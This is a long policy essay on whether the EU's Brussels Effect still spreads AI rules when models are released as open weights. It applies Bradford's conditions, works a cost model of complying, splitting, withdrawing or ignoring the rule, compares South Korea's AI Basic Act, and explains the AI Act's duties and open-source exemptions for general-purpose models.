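# Open-weight AI models and the Brussels Effect: do EU rules still spread when a model can be copied?

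## How EU rules spread through markets, and what changes when a model is released

The Brussels Effect is the spread of European Union rules to people and companies outside the EU. Companies that sell in Europe have to follow EU rules there, and many follow them everywhere because one product line costs less than two. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the effect in a 2012 article, *The Brussels Effect*, and extended the argument in a 2020 book of the same title. Bradford (2012) found the effect in antitrust, privacy, health and environmental law, and argued that other governments could do little to stop it.

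When the EU adopted its Artificial Intelligence Act in 2024, the Council of the EU announced that the law could set a global standard. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, traces that expectation to Bradford's theory. Bradford developed the theory using cases from chemicals, mergers, crops and websites, where a company keeps making the product or running the service and can change it when the rules change. But developers publish many finished AI models as files that people anywhere in the world can download, run and alter.

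### From a European rule to a worldwide product

Bradford distinguishes two forms of the effect. In the de facto effect, companies follow an EU rule outside the EU although no law there requires it. In the de jure effect, governments outside the EU adopt laws modelled on the EU's. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014), a shorter version of the 2012 article, describes how the de facto effect can lead to the de jure effect. Exporters that have already paid to meet the EU rule lobby their own governments to adopt it, so that competitors who sell only at home bear the same cost. Often only the de facto effect occurs, as in Bradford's examples of antitrust, privacy and food safety, where the United States kept its own rules while much of global business followed the EU's.

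Phone chargers show the whole sequence. A 2022 directive required new phones sold in the EU to charge through the same socket, USB-C. Apple had put its own connector on every new iPhone for a decade. It could have sold a USB-C iPhone in Europe and kept the old connector elsewhere, but as the Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* (2025) recounts, it chose to drop the old connector worldwide. American buyers got USB-C without any American law requiring it. By January 2025 the British government, no longer bound by EU directives, was considering its own USB-C requirement.

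People often use the term more loosely. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, lists four things called the Brussels Effect: EU laws that bind foreign companies directly, foreign statutes that copy EU ones, voluntary adoption by companies, and EU policies that enter international agreements and technical standards. Patrin (2021), reviewing Bradford's book, also notes that the EU exports its norms through bilateral and multilateral channels as well as unilateral ones. The first of Greenleaf's four, the direct reach of EU law, is the easiest to mistake for a market effect. A Chinese developer that changes its model for European users because the AI Act applies to it there is obeying the law, and a de facto effect begins only when it also gives the changed model to users in Brazil.

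### The five conditions

For its rules to spread this way, a jurisdiction first needs a market that foreign companies cannot do without. The market's overall size matters less than how much each company depends on it, which Bradford measures by comparing the company's sales in the EU with its sales at home and in third countries. An EU directive on recyclable parts and heavy metals in cars had almost no effect on American carmakers, who sold virtually nothing in Europe, while Korean and Japanese makers, who sold a lot there, adapted. The American economy has overtaken the EU's since Bradford wrote. The Centre for European Reform thinks this matters less than critics suppose, because exporters care about who imports, and Europe takes about 30 per cent of the world's services imports. Meta earns 22 per cent of its revenue in Europe and Apple 24 per cent.

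The second requirement is regulatory capacity, which means having officials with the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish companies that break them, as a last resort by excluding them from the market. Capacity is of little use without the political will to write strict rules. Strictness matters because a product that meets the strictest rules usually meets the laxer ones too. Until the 1980s, the United States set the stricter rules in consumer and environmental protection, and European companies adjusted to them.

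The rules also have to apply to inelastic targets, meaning that the regulated activity cannot easily move away. Shoppers in Lyon will not move abroad to avoid a food safety rule, so a company has to meet the rule to sell them food. Capital is easier to move, and Bradford points out that if the EU taxed financial transactions, traders could shift their business to financial centres elsewhere.

With these four conditions in place, the EU can make foreign companies obey its rules in Europe. The companies can still sell a laxer product elsewhere unless non-divisibility also holds, meaning that a separate EU version is impossible, unlawful or costlier than following the EU rule everywhere. In *The European Union in a globalised world*, an interview about the book, Bradford (2021) said that this condition contributes the most to the theory's analysis because it explains why some companies follow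 one rule worldwide while others take advantage of looser ones.

### Why a company does not make two versions

Sometimes the law leaves a company no way to treat the EU separately from other markets. In 2001 the European Commission blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, another American company, although the US authorities had cleared it. Two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another, so the European decision ended the deal worldwide. Bradford calls this legal non-divisibility.

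Technical non-divisibility arises when a company cannot practically separate its European operations from the rest. Bradford wrote in 2014 that Google had trouble isolating the data it collected in Europe and so changed how it handled data globally. Her other example is the EU's carbon market, which required airlines to buy permits for whole flights to and from European airports, even though only nine per cent of the emissions from a flight from San Francisco to London occur in EU airspace. (The EU soon suspended the charge for intercontinental flights, after other governments protested.) Bradford concedes that an airline could land on an island in the Atlantic and begin a second, shorter flight from there. The airline would lose passengers by making the detour, so the obstacle then is economic rather than technical.

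Non-divisibility is economic when a company could lawfully make two versions of a product but doing so would cost too much. After the EU passed REACH, its 2006 regulation on chemicals, Dow Chemical announced that all its production would comply, including what it sold outside Europe. Revlon, Unilever and L'Oréal reformulated all their products, and Estée Lauder applied a single safety standard to 95 per cent of its production. American farmers could grow genetically modified crops for the home market and other varieties for Europe, but they would need separate fields, equipment, storage and shipping containers, so some planted only what the EU had approved. Reputation can also lead a company to keep a single standard, because it may not want to signal to customers elsewhere that it takes better care of Europeans.

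When companies can easily separate their European business from the rest, they can follow EU rules only in Europe. Carmakers fit different technology for different emission standards. An employer can follow European rules on holidays in Europe and American ones in America. Film distributors put region codes on DVDs so that they can set release dates, prices and content country by country. Large technology companies have also limited software changes to Europe when they found the European version unattractive. The Centre for European Reform lists Microsoft's Windows without its own media player, Google's altered listings for shopping comparison sites, and Meta's paid subscriptions in place of targeted advertising. Bradford herself expected the technical barriers to separating markets to weaken over time, since companies that cannot yet separate them have a reason to develop the means.

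For AI, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) turns the condition into a comparison of costs. A company that has already built an EU-compliant product compares the cost of maintaining a second version with what it would lose by offering the compliant one everywhere. A second version costs most when compliance requires "early forking", a change to a fundamental feature early in development, after which the company may have to maintain two sets of technology in parallel. Crum doubts that AI will often be hard to divide, because developers already design phone apps for single countries, and a carmaker or medical device maker can adapt the AI inside its product for each market. But his argument is about applications. The general model underneath them costs far more to build twice, so early forking describes it better than the phone app comparison does.

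### What a developer hands over with the weights

A language model or an image generator is a long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a program runs the calculation on an example, measures the error in the result, and shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The program repeats this over an enormous quantity of text or images. The final numbers are called the weights, and anyone who has them can run the model and change it. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Training such a model can cost millions of dollars, but copying it costs about as much as copying any other file of that size.

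Most people use AI models as a hosted service. The host runs the model on computers it owns or rents and answers requests over the internet. Users receive only the answers, while the weights stay on the host's computers. A developer that hosts its own model can retrain it, add a filter, keep records of what people ask, block users from a given country, or shut the model down. It also collects the revenue, through subscriptions or a charge for the amount of text the model processes.

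A developer that releases an open-weight model gives up most of its control over it. The developer uploads the weights to a public site, such as the one run by the American company Hugging Face, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model without asking the developer. Rival cloud companies can host it and keep the fees. The developer can publish an improved version later but cannot make people switch to it, and copies already downloaded keep working even if the developer deletes its page. It also cannot stop others from changing the model, for example by fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, usually with far less computation than the original training. A few hundred examples and a day on a rented machine can be enough to give a model a new speciality or to stop it from refusing dangerous requests, and whoever does this can publish the result.

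Developers earn nothing from the download itself. Some charge for their own hosted version of the model, for support, or for a licence that large companies need. Others publish weights to help sell something else, such as cloud computing. The same open-weight model may reach European users through the developer's website, another company's cloud, and a disk in their own office. An open-weight model is not necessarily open source, because the developer may keep the training data secret and attach a licence that limits how people use the file.

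### The five conditions after a release

Releasing a model does not shrink the European market. A developer that also sells subscriptions, advertising or cloud services in the EU has as much to lose there as any exporter. The EU's market power is weaker over developers who publish a model and sell little. Bradford measures that power by comparing sales in the EU with sales elsewhere, and free downloads count towards neither. The Centre for European Reform argues that digital services may be more exposed to EU pressure than physical goods, since an online company can already reach users worldwide at almost no extra cost and so cannot make up for lost European revenue by diverting its service elsewhere. This reasoning is sound for a company with European revenue but does not apply to a developer with none.

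The EU keeps part of its regulatory capacity when a developer publishes a model's weights. Its officials still have their expertise and can still fine a company with assets within reach, but their threat to exclude a model from the market is weaker. Suppose the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models (those that can do many different tasks and be built into many systems), wants a model off the European market. A developer that hosts the model can cut off European users the same day, but one that has released the weights can only take down its own download page. The authorities would then have to pursue the hosts and businesses that hold copies, who are far more numerous and whom they may not be able to identify.

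Legislators decide how strict the rules are. Releasing a model does not change that strictness, except where legislators choose to ease the rules for open models, as the AI Act does for some of them.

Open-weight models appear to meet the condition of inelastic targets, since European users stay put whether the model arrives as a service or as a file. In Bradford's account, however, immobile consumers matter because they give the regulator leverage over the company, which must either supply goods that meet the rule or give up the market. With open weights, unlike with chemicals or air travel, the company can stay out of Europe while its product comes in. The shopper in Lyon can download the file from a server in Singapore or copy it from a friend's drive, even if the developer has never sold, shipped or offered anything in France.

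### One file, divided access

Non-divisibility, the condition the theory depends on most, has two opposing implications once a developer releases a model's weights. For any rule about what goes into a model before release, the file is about as indivisible as a product can be, because every copy of a given release holds the same numbers. If the developer left certain books out of the training data to satisfy European copyright law, the copy in Jakarta was trained without them too. To give the rest of the world a different model, the developer would have to train a second one, which is the most expensive form of early forking, or at least fine-tune a second version and publish both.

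A developer can easily offer a model's weights in some regions and not others. The licence sets out who may use the weights and for what, and one sentence in it can withhold permission from everyone in the EU, without the developer having to train a second model. The closest of Bradford's examples is the DVD, where the film can be identical on every disc and the region code still splits the market. But region codes work because players are built not to play discs from other regions, and nothing comparable enforces a licence clause. Even if the developer blocks European visitors from its download page, copies will still cross the border, so the clause restricts the legal right to use the model more than it restricts actual use.

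Legal non-divisibility does not prevent a developer from withholding a model from the EU either. The AI Act's duties for models begin when someone places a model on the EU market, which means making it available there for the first time, for payment or free of charge. While a merger has to be lawful everywhere at once, a developer can offer a model in Canada and withhold it from Europe without breaking any European rule.

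Releasing a model's weights also changes who can make separate versions for different markets. Dow decided whether to make one line of chemicals or two, and its customers bought what it made. But anyone with a copy of a model's weights can make a second version. A company in Texas can fine-tune away behaviour that the developer trained in to meet EU rules, and a company in Munich can add what EU law requires to a model whose developer never considered Europe. So even if everyone downloads the same file on release day, people in different countries may be running different models a month later.

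Some rules apply to how a model is operated and cannot be built into its weights. Duties to tell people that they are talking to a machine, or to keep records of how a system behaves, must be carried out by someone while the model is running. The operator can do this only for European users, much as an employer applies European holiday rules only to staff in Europe. Whether operators make this distinction depends on their costs and customers, not on the weights.

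The de jure effect depends less on how a developer distributes its model. One route does become weaker, because developers that never adjusted to a European rule have no reason to lobby their own governments for it. But Bradford also describes routes that do not depend on companies. Governments copy EU statutes because they are detailed, available in many languages and accompanied by offers of technical help, and because copying saves drafting work for countries with few specialists. A government that copied the EU's AI rules would gain authority over the hosts and businesses on its own territory, whatever the original developer had decided, but would face the same difficulty as the EU with unregistered copies.

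EU rules may shape what a person in Jakarta or São Paulo gets when running an open-weight model. Their effects may be built into the model's weights, or they may come through the company that hosts the model or through a law that a nearby government has copied from the EU. Alternatively, the developer may have excluded the EU from the licence and changed nothing else.

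## What a developer gains by complying, splitting, withdrawing or ignoring the rule

A developer facing a European rule can follow it in every country, make a separate version for the EU, keep its model out of the EU, or change nothing and hope that no regulator acts. EU rules spread through the market only if developers follow them everywhere. Forecasts of what AI companies would choose began to appear while the AI Act was still a draft, and the forecasters were mostly thinking of companies that sell products or run services.

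### What the forecasters expected

In August 2022 Siegmann and Anderljung examined the draft AI Act use by use and tentatively concluded that parts of it would spread through both companies and foreign legislation. They concentrated on what the draft called high-risk systems, such as AI in medical devices or software that helps decide whom to hire. Providers of these systems would have to manage risks, document how the system works, test its accuracy and let people oversee it. The Commission estimated that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market would be high-risk, and that the rules would add 6 to 10 per cent to the cost of developing one. A study it had ordered put the added cost as high as 17 per cent.

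Siegmann and Anderljung thought EU rules were most likely to spread abroad through medical devices. Manufacturers tend to sell one version worldwide because much of their development spending goes on studies proving that the device is safe and effective, and a second version could require repeating them. Hiring and task-allocation software, they thought, might also spread EU rules. They expected little effect abroad from rules on credit scoring, policing or border control, where suppliers mostly serve one country or region. They also expected little from the Act's outright bans, since a company can withdraw a banned product from Europe and keep selling it elsewhere.

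The draft Act had no rules for foundation models, which the Act now calls general-purpose AI models, and in 2022 EU legislators were still arguing about whether to add some. Siegmann and Anderljung thought EU rules might reach these models anyway. A company building a hiring tool on someone else's language model would need to describe the model's training in its own paperwork, and might pay extra for a model that already met the rules. The developer might also comply to protect its reputation, or because it wanted to sell high-risk products itself. Whether it then offered the compliant model everywhere would depend on whether the rule required early forking, such as training on different data, or only fine-tuning or an output filter. A developer could instead forbid risky uses, as OpenAI did at the time for GPT-3 applications that helped decide who got credit, a job or housing.

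The final Act includes rules for general-purpose models, so EU law now reaches them directly. Most of the forecast is still untested, because the Act's transparency duties and the power to enforce its general-purpose rules took effect only in August 2026, according to a ZDNet Korea report by 이 and 남 (2026), *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"*, and the high-risk duties come later. Pressure from business customers also applies more to hosted models than to open weights, because whoever downloads a model gets a licence but no promise of help. If the model falls short of what European customers need, the downloader can fine-tune it instead of asking the developer for a better one.

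In Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (2022), Alex Engler argued that manufacturers of physical products would often follow the Act worldwide, because every variation in a production line costs money, but that software companies would have less reason to, because code is easier to vary. He thought their choice would depend on how closely a system ties its users together. LinkedIn's models learn from users in all countries at once, so a change made for Europe would probably apply to everyone. A developer of résumé-screening software already builds separate models for different job openings, and perhaps for different regions, so it has little reason to follow EU rules outside Europe. It might keep logs everywhere, since the logging code costs little to reuse, but outside Europe skip human oversight and careful data cleaning, which cost money each time.

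Unlike LinkedIn, an open-weight model running on an office computer in Nairobi shares no data with European users, and the office alone decides whether to keep logs. Engler's reasoning therefore implies that rules about how people operate a model would spread even less than he predicted for résumé screening. The same reasoning doesn't extend to rules about training data, because the developer chose that data before the office downloaded the model.

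Engler did expect one rule to spread widely, the duty to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot. Adding a line to a website costs almost nothing, so companies would show it to all visitors, although phone apps made for single countries might leave it out. The EU duty is too new to tell whether he was right. His prediction has also become harder to test because South Korea began requiring similar notices in January 2026, so a notice on a Korean website is no longer evidence of pressure from the European market.

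Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, agreed that the Act would have a limited effect abroad, but worried about what it would export. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it based the Act on its power to regulate the single market and took the method from product safety law, which treats risk as the probability of an accident multiplied by its severity. That formula works less well for rights than for injuries caused by machines, because some harms to rights are hard to measure and others build up from many acts that are each nearly harmless. The Act also leaves companies and private standards bodies to turn its abstract requirements into software.

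If the Act became the world's standard, people might take complying with it as proof that a system respects their rights, and companies might neglect the harms the Act's method misses. Governments outside the EU are free to legislate on rights directly, but Almada and Radu thought those with few technical experts might copy the EU's text, including its gaps.

This fear depends on governments copying the Act's product-safety method, and few have. South Korea's law leaves out the heavy pre-sale checks that the EU took from product safety law. Anda Bologa writes for the Center for European Policy Analysis that Switzerland decided against copying the Act and will instead build the Council of Europe's convention on AI into its existing laws. Almada and Radu thought this convention, a human rights treaty, could make up for the Act's weaknesses, though they criticised the EU for steering the negotiations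 towards its own approach.

They were more confident that EU rules would spread for general-purpose models, because few companies can afford to train one, most others build on those companies' models, and a small company cannot make its own non-European version of a model it only rents. It can do so if the weights are open, so their argument then holds only for features that fine-tuning cannot cheaply change.

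### The four options in numbers

A simplified version of Siegmann and Anderljung's cost comparison, with withdrawing and ignoring the rule added as options, shows why releasing a model's weights changes whether EU rules spread.

Let E be what the developer gains from the EU and R what it gains from the rest of the world. For a free release, the gain may be customers for a paid service, recruits or reputation. Complying with the rule costs F, and a separate EU version costs an extra S. If the developer uses the EU version everywhere, it loses a share d of R, perhaps because that version does less or costs more to run.

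Complying everywhere brings in E + (1 − d) × R − F, and splitting brings in E + R − F − S. E and F are the same in both, so complying everywhere brings in more when S is greater than d × R, that is, when a second version would cost more than the business it would save. Withdrawing from the EU brings in R.

The table applies this to a paid service and to a release of weights. All the numbers are invented, and amounts of money are in millions of euros. Both cases have F = 3 and d = 2 per cent. The paid service has E = 20, R = 80 and S = 5, while the weight release has E = 2, R = 10 and S = 0.1. In the last row, p is the chance that the authorities act against a developer that ignores the rule. If they do, the developer loses E and pays a fine of 15.

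| Option | Formula | Paid service | Weight release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply everywhere | E + (1 − d) × R − F | 95.4 | 8.8 |
| Split | E + R − F − S | 92 | 8.9 |
| Withdraw | R | 80 | 10 |
| Ignore | E + R − p × (E + 15) | 100 − 35p | 12 − 17p |

The company with the paid service complies everywhere, because a separate version would cost it 5, while giving everyone the European version would cost it only 1.6, or 2 per cent of 80. Customers in Brazil therefore get what the EU required, as Bradford's theory predicts.

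The developer that releases weights can make a second version for 0.1, because it only has to fine-tune and upload another copy. Giving everyone the EU version would cost it 0.2, so splitting is slightly better than complying everywhere. Withdrawing is better than both, because the developer would otherwise spend 3 on compliance to keep 2. It therefore excludes the EU in its licence, leaves the model unchanged and keeps its 10.

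Ignoring the rule would earn the paid service 100 if nobody enforced it. For the service, ignoring the rule beats complying everywhere as long as p, the chance of being caught, is below about 13 per cent. For the weight release, it beats withdrawing if p is below about 12 per cent. The two thresholds are close by coincidence. The service would lose 35 if caught and the release 17, but the service also saves more by not complying.

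The outcome therefore depends on enforcement. If both developers put the risk of enforcement at 5 per cent, both ignore the rule, and there is no compliant version to spread. Siegmann and Anderljung warned more generally that, without enforcement, companies could disregard the rules even inside the EU.

The authorities also have to be able to collect the fine. A developer with no office or assets in Europe could refuse to pay. It could still lose the paid service's European revenue, so it would comply for that service if p were above 23 per cent. For the weight release, ignoring the rule would bring in 12 − 2p, which is more than withdrawing would bring in unless p were 100 per cent. Even the loss of 2 is doubtful, because Europeans could go on using the copies they already had. Such a developer may still exclude the EU out of caution or respect for the law, but the threat of punishment gives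 it little reason to.

### When an open-weight developer would comply

Now suppose the developer of the open-weight model starts selling hosting or support in Europe. With the other numbers unchanged, obeying the rule becomes worthwhile once E passes 3.1, the cost of complying plus the cost of a separate version. If E is 6, splitting brings in 12.9, complying everywhere 12.8 and withdrawing 10. The developer therefore obeys the rule in Europe but still publishes a different version for everyone else.

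The rule spreads only if a second version costs more than the business it would save. If the rule concerns training data, the developer may have to train a second model, and S might be 5 instead of 0.1. Splitting then brings in only 8, so the developer releases the compliant model worldwide. A rule can also spread if complying with it doesn't drive away users abroad. Siegmann and Anderljung expected companies to share technical documentation everywhere once they had written it for the EU, since some customers would welcome it and few would object. With d at zero, complying everywhere brings in 13, slightly more than the 12.9 from splitting. Some users may prefer a compliant product. The CE mark, which manufacturers put on many products to declare that they meet EU rules, counts as a sign of quality in Australia and New Zealand. If users abroad prefer the compliant model, d is negative, and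 complying everywhere brings in more than splitting, whatever a second version costs.

A developer with a larger European business is also easier to deter. The developer gains by ignoring the rule if p is below about 15 per cent when E is 6, but only if p is below about 9 per cent when E is 20.

Legislators can change the result by lowering F, the cost of compliance. If they cut it from 3 to 1 by excusing open-weight developers from some duties, the developer with only 2 to gain in Europe would stay, because splitting would bring in 10.9, compared with 10 from withdrawing. Europeans would keep lawful access to the model, but the dropped duties could no longer spread outside Europe.

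### How a copied law reaches people the market cannot

Market pressure affects developers, but not a clinic in Busan that downloads a model, fine-tunes it on its own records and treats only local patients. The clinic sells nothing in Europe, and it may have chosen a model whose developer withdrew from the EU or ignored its rules. If South Korea passes a similar law, however, the clinic has to follow it because it operates there. If the Korean authorities know that the clinic is using an AI system, they can inspect the clinic, order it to change the system or fine it, without needing leverage over the developer.

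Siegmann and Anderljung described four ways other countries might come to adopt a law like the EU's. Governments may copy the EU's law because it seems to meet their needs, or because the EU has promoted its approach in negotiations and standards bodies. Companies that already comply may lobby for the same rules at home. The EU may also offer easier access to its market in return for equivalent rules, as it does with personal data, but they thought this unlikely for AI because the draft Act made no such offer. They expected plain copying and international standards to have the most influence.

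In Bradford's account, lobbying links the de facto effect to the de jure effect, but in this invented example the link fails for an open-weight developer that withdraws from Europe. The company that complies everywhere already bears a cost of 4.6, so it has a motive to lobby for a law that makes its domestic competitors pay too. The developer that withdrew has spent nothing, and the same law would cost it 3, so it has a strong motive to lobby against it.

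Even among companies that do comply, the evidence for this route is thin. Siegmann and Anderljung found only one clear case that began with an EU law. In the 1990s, European companies subject to the EU's environmental audit scheme joined with green groups to promote it abroad. This led in 1996 to ISO 14001, an international standard based on the scheme, but it is a voluntary standard rather than a foreign law. After the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, the heads of Apple, Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, called for an American privacy law in speeches, but Siegmann and Anderljung could not tell how much the companies actually lobbied for one.

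In 2026 Amazon's cloud business, AWS, held up South Korea's AI law as a model. It praised the country for spending the law's first year on guidance instead of punishment, and it wanted rules built on international standards, according to 심 (2026), *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*, a report for the Korean news agency Newspim. From Washington, Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, asked Europe to simplify its rules because they burden American companies. Neither wants other governments to copy the EU's Act. Engler had made a more modest prediction than Bradford, that multinationals would resist national laws that conflict with the EU's. AWS's preference for common standards fits Engler's prediction better.

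### How far governments have copied the Act

Sceptics point to how few governments have followed the EU. In her essay for CEPA, written after South Korea passed its law in December 2024, Bologa found that only Peru had enacted laws that echoed the Act, and she doubted that it had the officials to enforce them. Canada and Brazil were still drafting similar laws. Norway was adopting the Act, but largely because it belongs to the EU's single market by treaty. Britain, Japan, Singapore, Australia and New Zealand preferred voluntary guidance or existing laws, and the Trump administration had told American agencies to remove barriers to AI.

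The essay gives several reasons why other governments might not copy the Act. It combines product safety checks, tests of fundamental rights and voluntary codes in one statute that even European lawyers struggle to read, which makes it a poor text to copy. The EU also acted before international talks on AI had produced common ground. Companies have to pay for much of their compliance before they can sell anything, which puts off governments that hope to attract start-ups. Almost every government wanted to protect privacy when the EU's data protection rules spread, whereas many expect more benefit than harm from AI. Bologa allowed that a scandal could change this, since a government in a hurry would have a finished EU law to copy.

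South Korea is the main example on the other side. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, making it the second jurisdiction, after the EU, with a comprehensive AI law (Yoo, 2026, *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*). Eichen, in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, describes the law as following those of the EU and Colorado. The US International Trade Administration, in *South Korea AI Basic Act*, tells American exporters that the law is distinct from "the more prescriptive EU model".

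Like the EU, South Korea sorts AI by risk, requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI, and adds duties for the largest models. Those extra duties may apply to a system whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Companies with "high-impact" systems must assess risks and provide for human oversight, but they need no outside audit before launch. South Korea has no bans like the EU's on certain uses of AI. Its highest fine is 30 million won, or about €21,000, while the EU's can reach 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

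The EU law probably had some influence on South Korea's, which passed a few months later and used some of the same concepts. But the similarity does not prove that the EU caused the Korean law, because, as Siegmann and Anderljung warned, two governments may adopt similar rules when they face the same problem. South Korea also attached tax breaks and research funds meant to build up its own AI industry. The Korean companies and experts whom 이 and 남 consulted expected the start of EU enforcement to change little in Korea, because the Korean law already applied there.

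The Korean law covers products built on open weights because it applies to businesses that offer AI products and services. A start-up in Seoul that builds a chatbot on downloaded weights must tell users that they are dealing with AI, regardless of the model developer's view of Korean or European law. Some start-ups complained that the law's wording was too vague to follow with confidence, according to Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (2026).

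Korea's law has a weaker hold on a foreign developer that only publishes weights. According to the International Trade Administration, a company without a Korean office may have to appoint a local representative if it had at least 1 trillion won in total revenue the year before, 10 billion won in revenue from AI services, or a million Korean users a day. A small laboratory that uploads a model and sells nothing could fall below all three thresholds.

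Even for the start-up in Seoul, the fine is a minor threat. If compliance cost more than €21,000, the start-up would save money by paying the maximum fine once, even if it were certain to be caught. An order to correct or suspend its service is a greater threat. For now the risk of either is low, because the government has put off most investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as a death.

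Members of South Korea's parliament are already trying to change the law. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026. One would divide the duty to label AI-generated content between model developers, who would have to add a machine-readable mark, and companies that build services on the models, which would have to add a mark that people can recognise. If the bill passes, the authorities could enforce the visible label against any company with a business in South Korea. But they could punish a foreign developer of open weights only if it had revenue or assets in the country, which is the same problem the EU faces.

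## What the AI Act asks of open-weight models

The AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are based. A laboratory in Toronto with no office, staff or customers in Europe might train a language model and upload the weights to Hugging Face. Its obligations under the Act would depend on how much computation it used, what its licence allows and whether it wants Europeans to have the model.

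The Act leaves several key terms vague, so developers turn to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, partly to postpone the duties on high-risk systems, as the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains. The amendments did not change the provisions that matter most for open-weight models, the systemic-risk threshold and the open-source exemptions, as shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

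### Which models count as general-purpose

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can perform many different tasks competently and that other companies can build into their own products. Developers cannot easily check a model against this definition, so the European Commission offers a rule of thumb. A model probably counts if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn a written description into images or video.

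An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. For many language models the guidelines estimate the total as

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, the words and fragments of words in the training text. The 6 arises because the computer performs about two operations per weight to process a token and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

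One of the Commission's examples has only 600 million weights but exceeds the threshold, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, which took about 1.3 × 10^23 operations. Another is more than six times as large, with 3.8 billion weights, but falls short because training it on 3.3 trillion tokens took only 7.5 × 10^22 operations.

The Commission's consultation draft had suggested a threshold ten times lower, at 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised it after deciding that some of the small models used to set the original figure were unrepresentative, because academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research. A university that publishes a small experimental model therefore usually has no obligations under these rules.

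The compute threshold is only an indication. A model that can only transcribe speech, play chess or forecast the weather does not meet the definition, however much computation was used to train it. A model below the threshold is still covered if it is unusually versatile. If the Toronto laboratory trained a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, it used 7.2 × 10^23 operations, which is above the threshold. The rules cover that model because it can also write about any subject.

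### When a free download reaches the EU market

Offering a model as a free download can count as placing it on the EU market if the developer supplies it "in the course of a commercial activity". The European Commission lists uploading a model to a public repository for direct download as one example. Hugging Face is available in both France and Canada, so when the Toronto laboratory uploads its model there, it places the model on the EU market at the same time as it releases it everywhere else.

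The laboratory is also the provider, because it developed the model and released it under its own name. Hugging Face is not the provider, because the guidelines assign that role to the developer even when another company hosts the file. If several organisations develop a model together, the provider is usually the one that coordinates the work. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than about a third of the computation used to train the original.

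The term "commercial activity" leaves some doubt about developers that are not businesses. The guidelines refer to the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product law, which counts a non-profit as commercial if it supplies goods in a business-related context and otherwise calls for a case-by-case judgment. A student who uploads a model as a hobby would have a good argument for being outside the rules, but a company that gives a model away to attract customers would not.

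The duties began on 2 August 2025 for models new to the market. Developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They need not retrain a model or make it unlearn data where that is impossible or disproportionately burdensome, but they must disclose and justify each such case. The rules can therefore change what developers publish about an older model without changing its weights.

### What an open-source licence saves the developer

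Article 53 gives every provider of a general-purpose model four basic duties. The provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand the model's abilities and limits. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and it must publish a summary of the content it used for training. Under Article 54, a provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, who keeps the technical documentation for ten years and deals with the AI Office.

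Articles 53(2) and 54(6) excuse open-source developers from the documentation and the representative, unless their model poses systemic risk.

| Duty | Open-source model | Model under a more restrictive licence | Model with systemic risk, under any licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | No | Yes | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
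| EU representative, for developers based elsewhere | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk testing and mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

Many open-weight models do not qualify as open source, because the European Commission reads the licence condition strictly. Anyone must be able to obtain, use, change and redistribute the model without paying. A licence fails if it allows only research use, forbids redistribution, or makes companies above a certain number of users apply for a separate licence. The developer may ask for credit and require people who pass the model on to use the same terms. It may also forbid uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the ban is proportionate and does not unfairly single out particular groups. The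 developer can check the identity of people who download the model, but cannot unfairly turn them away because of their country of origin.

The developer also loses the exemption if it makes money from access to the model. That includes charging businesses while letting academics use the model free, or offering the model only on a website with paid advertising. Demanding users' personal data also counts, unless the developer needs the data strictly for security. The developer may still sell optional extras, such as support or a premium version. So a developer that gives its weights away to help sell cloud computing can keep the exemption and still earn revenue in Europe.

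Finally, the developer has to publish the weights, a description of the model's architecture, and information about its use. That information must cover the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limits, and what a company needs to build it into a product. An exempt developer therefore still writes some documentation, but only once, for the public, and can leave out much of what the AI Office could otherwise demand.

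The copyright policy and the training summary remain mandatory because a model's weights do not show what it was trained on, such as whether the data included a particular novel. EU copyright law lets authors and publishers opt their works out of the automated copying that AI training involves, and the policy has to explain how the developer finds and respects those opt-outs. Recital 106 of the Act applies this duty wherever the training takes place.

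The copyright policy and the training-data summary are the duties most likely to affect people outside Europe, because every copy of the model comes from the same training data and anyone can read the summary. The summary does not have to list every work, so how much the training data changes depends on how seriously the developer takes its own policy. Siegmann and Anderljung also expected technical documentation to spread, but open-source developers do not have to write it.

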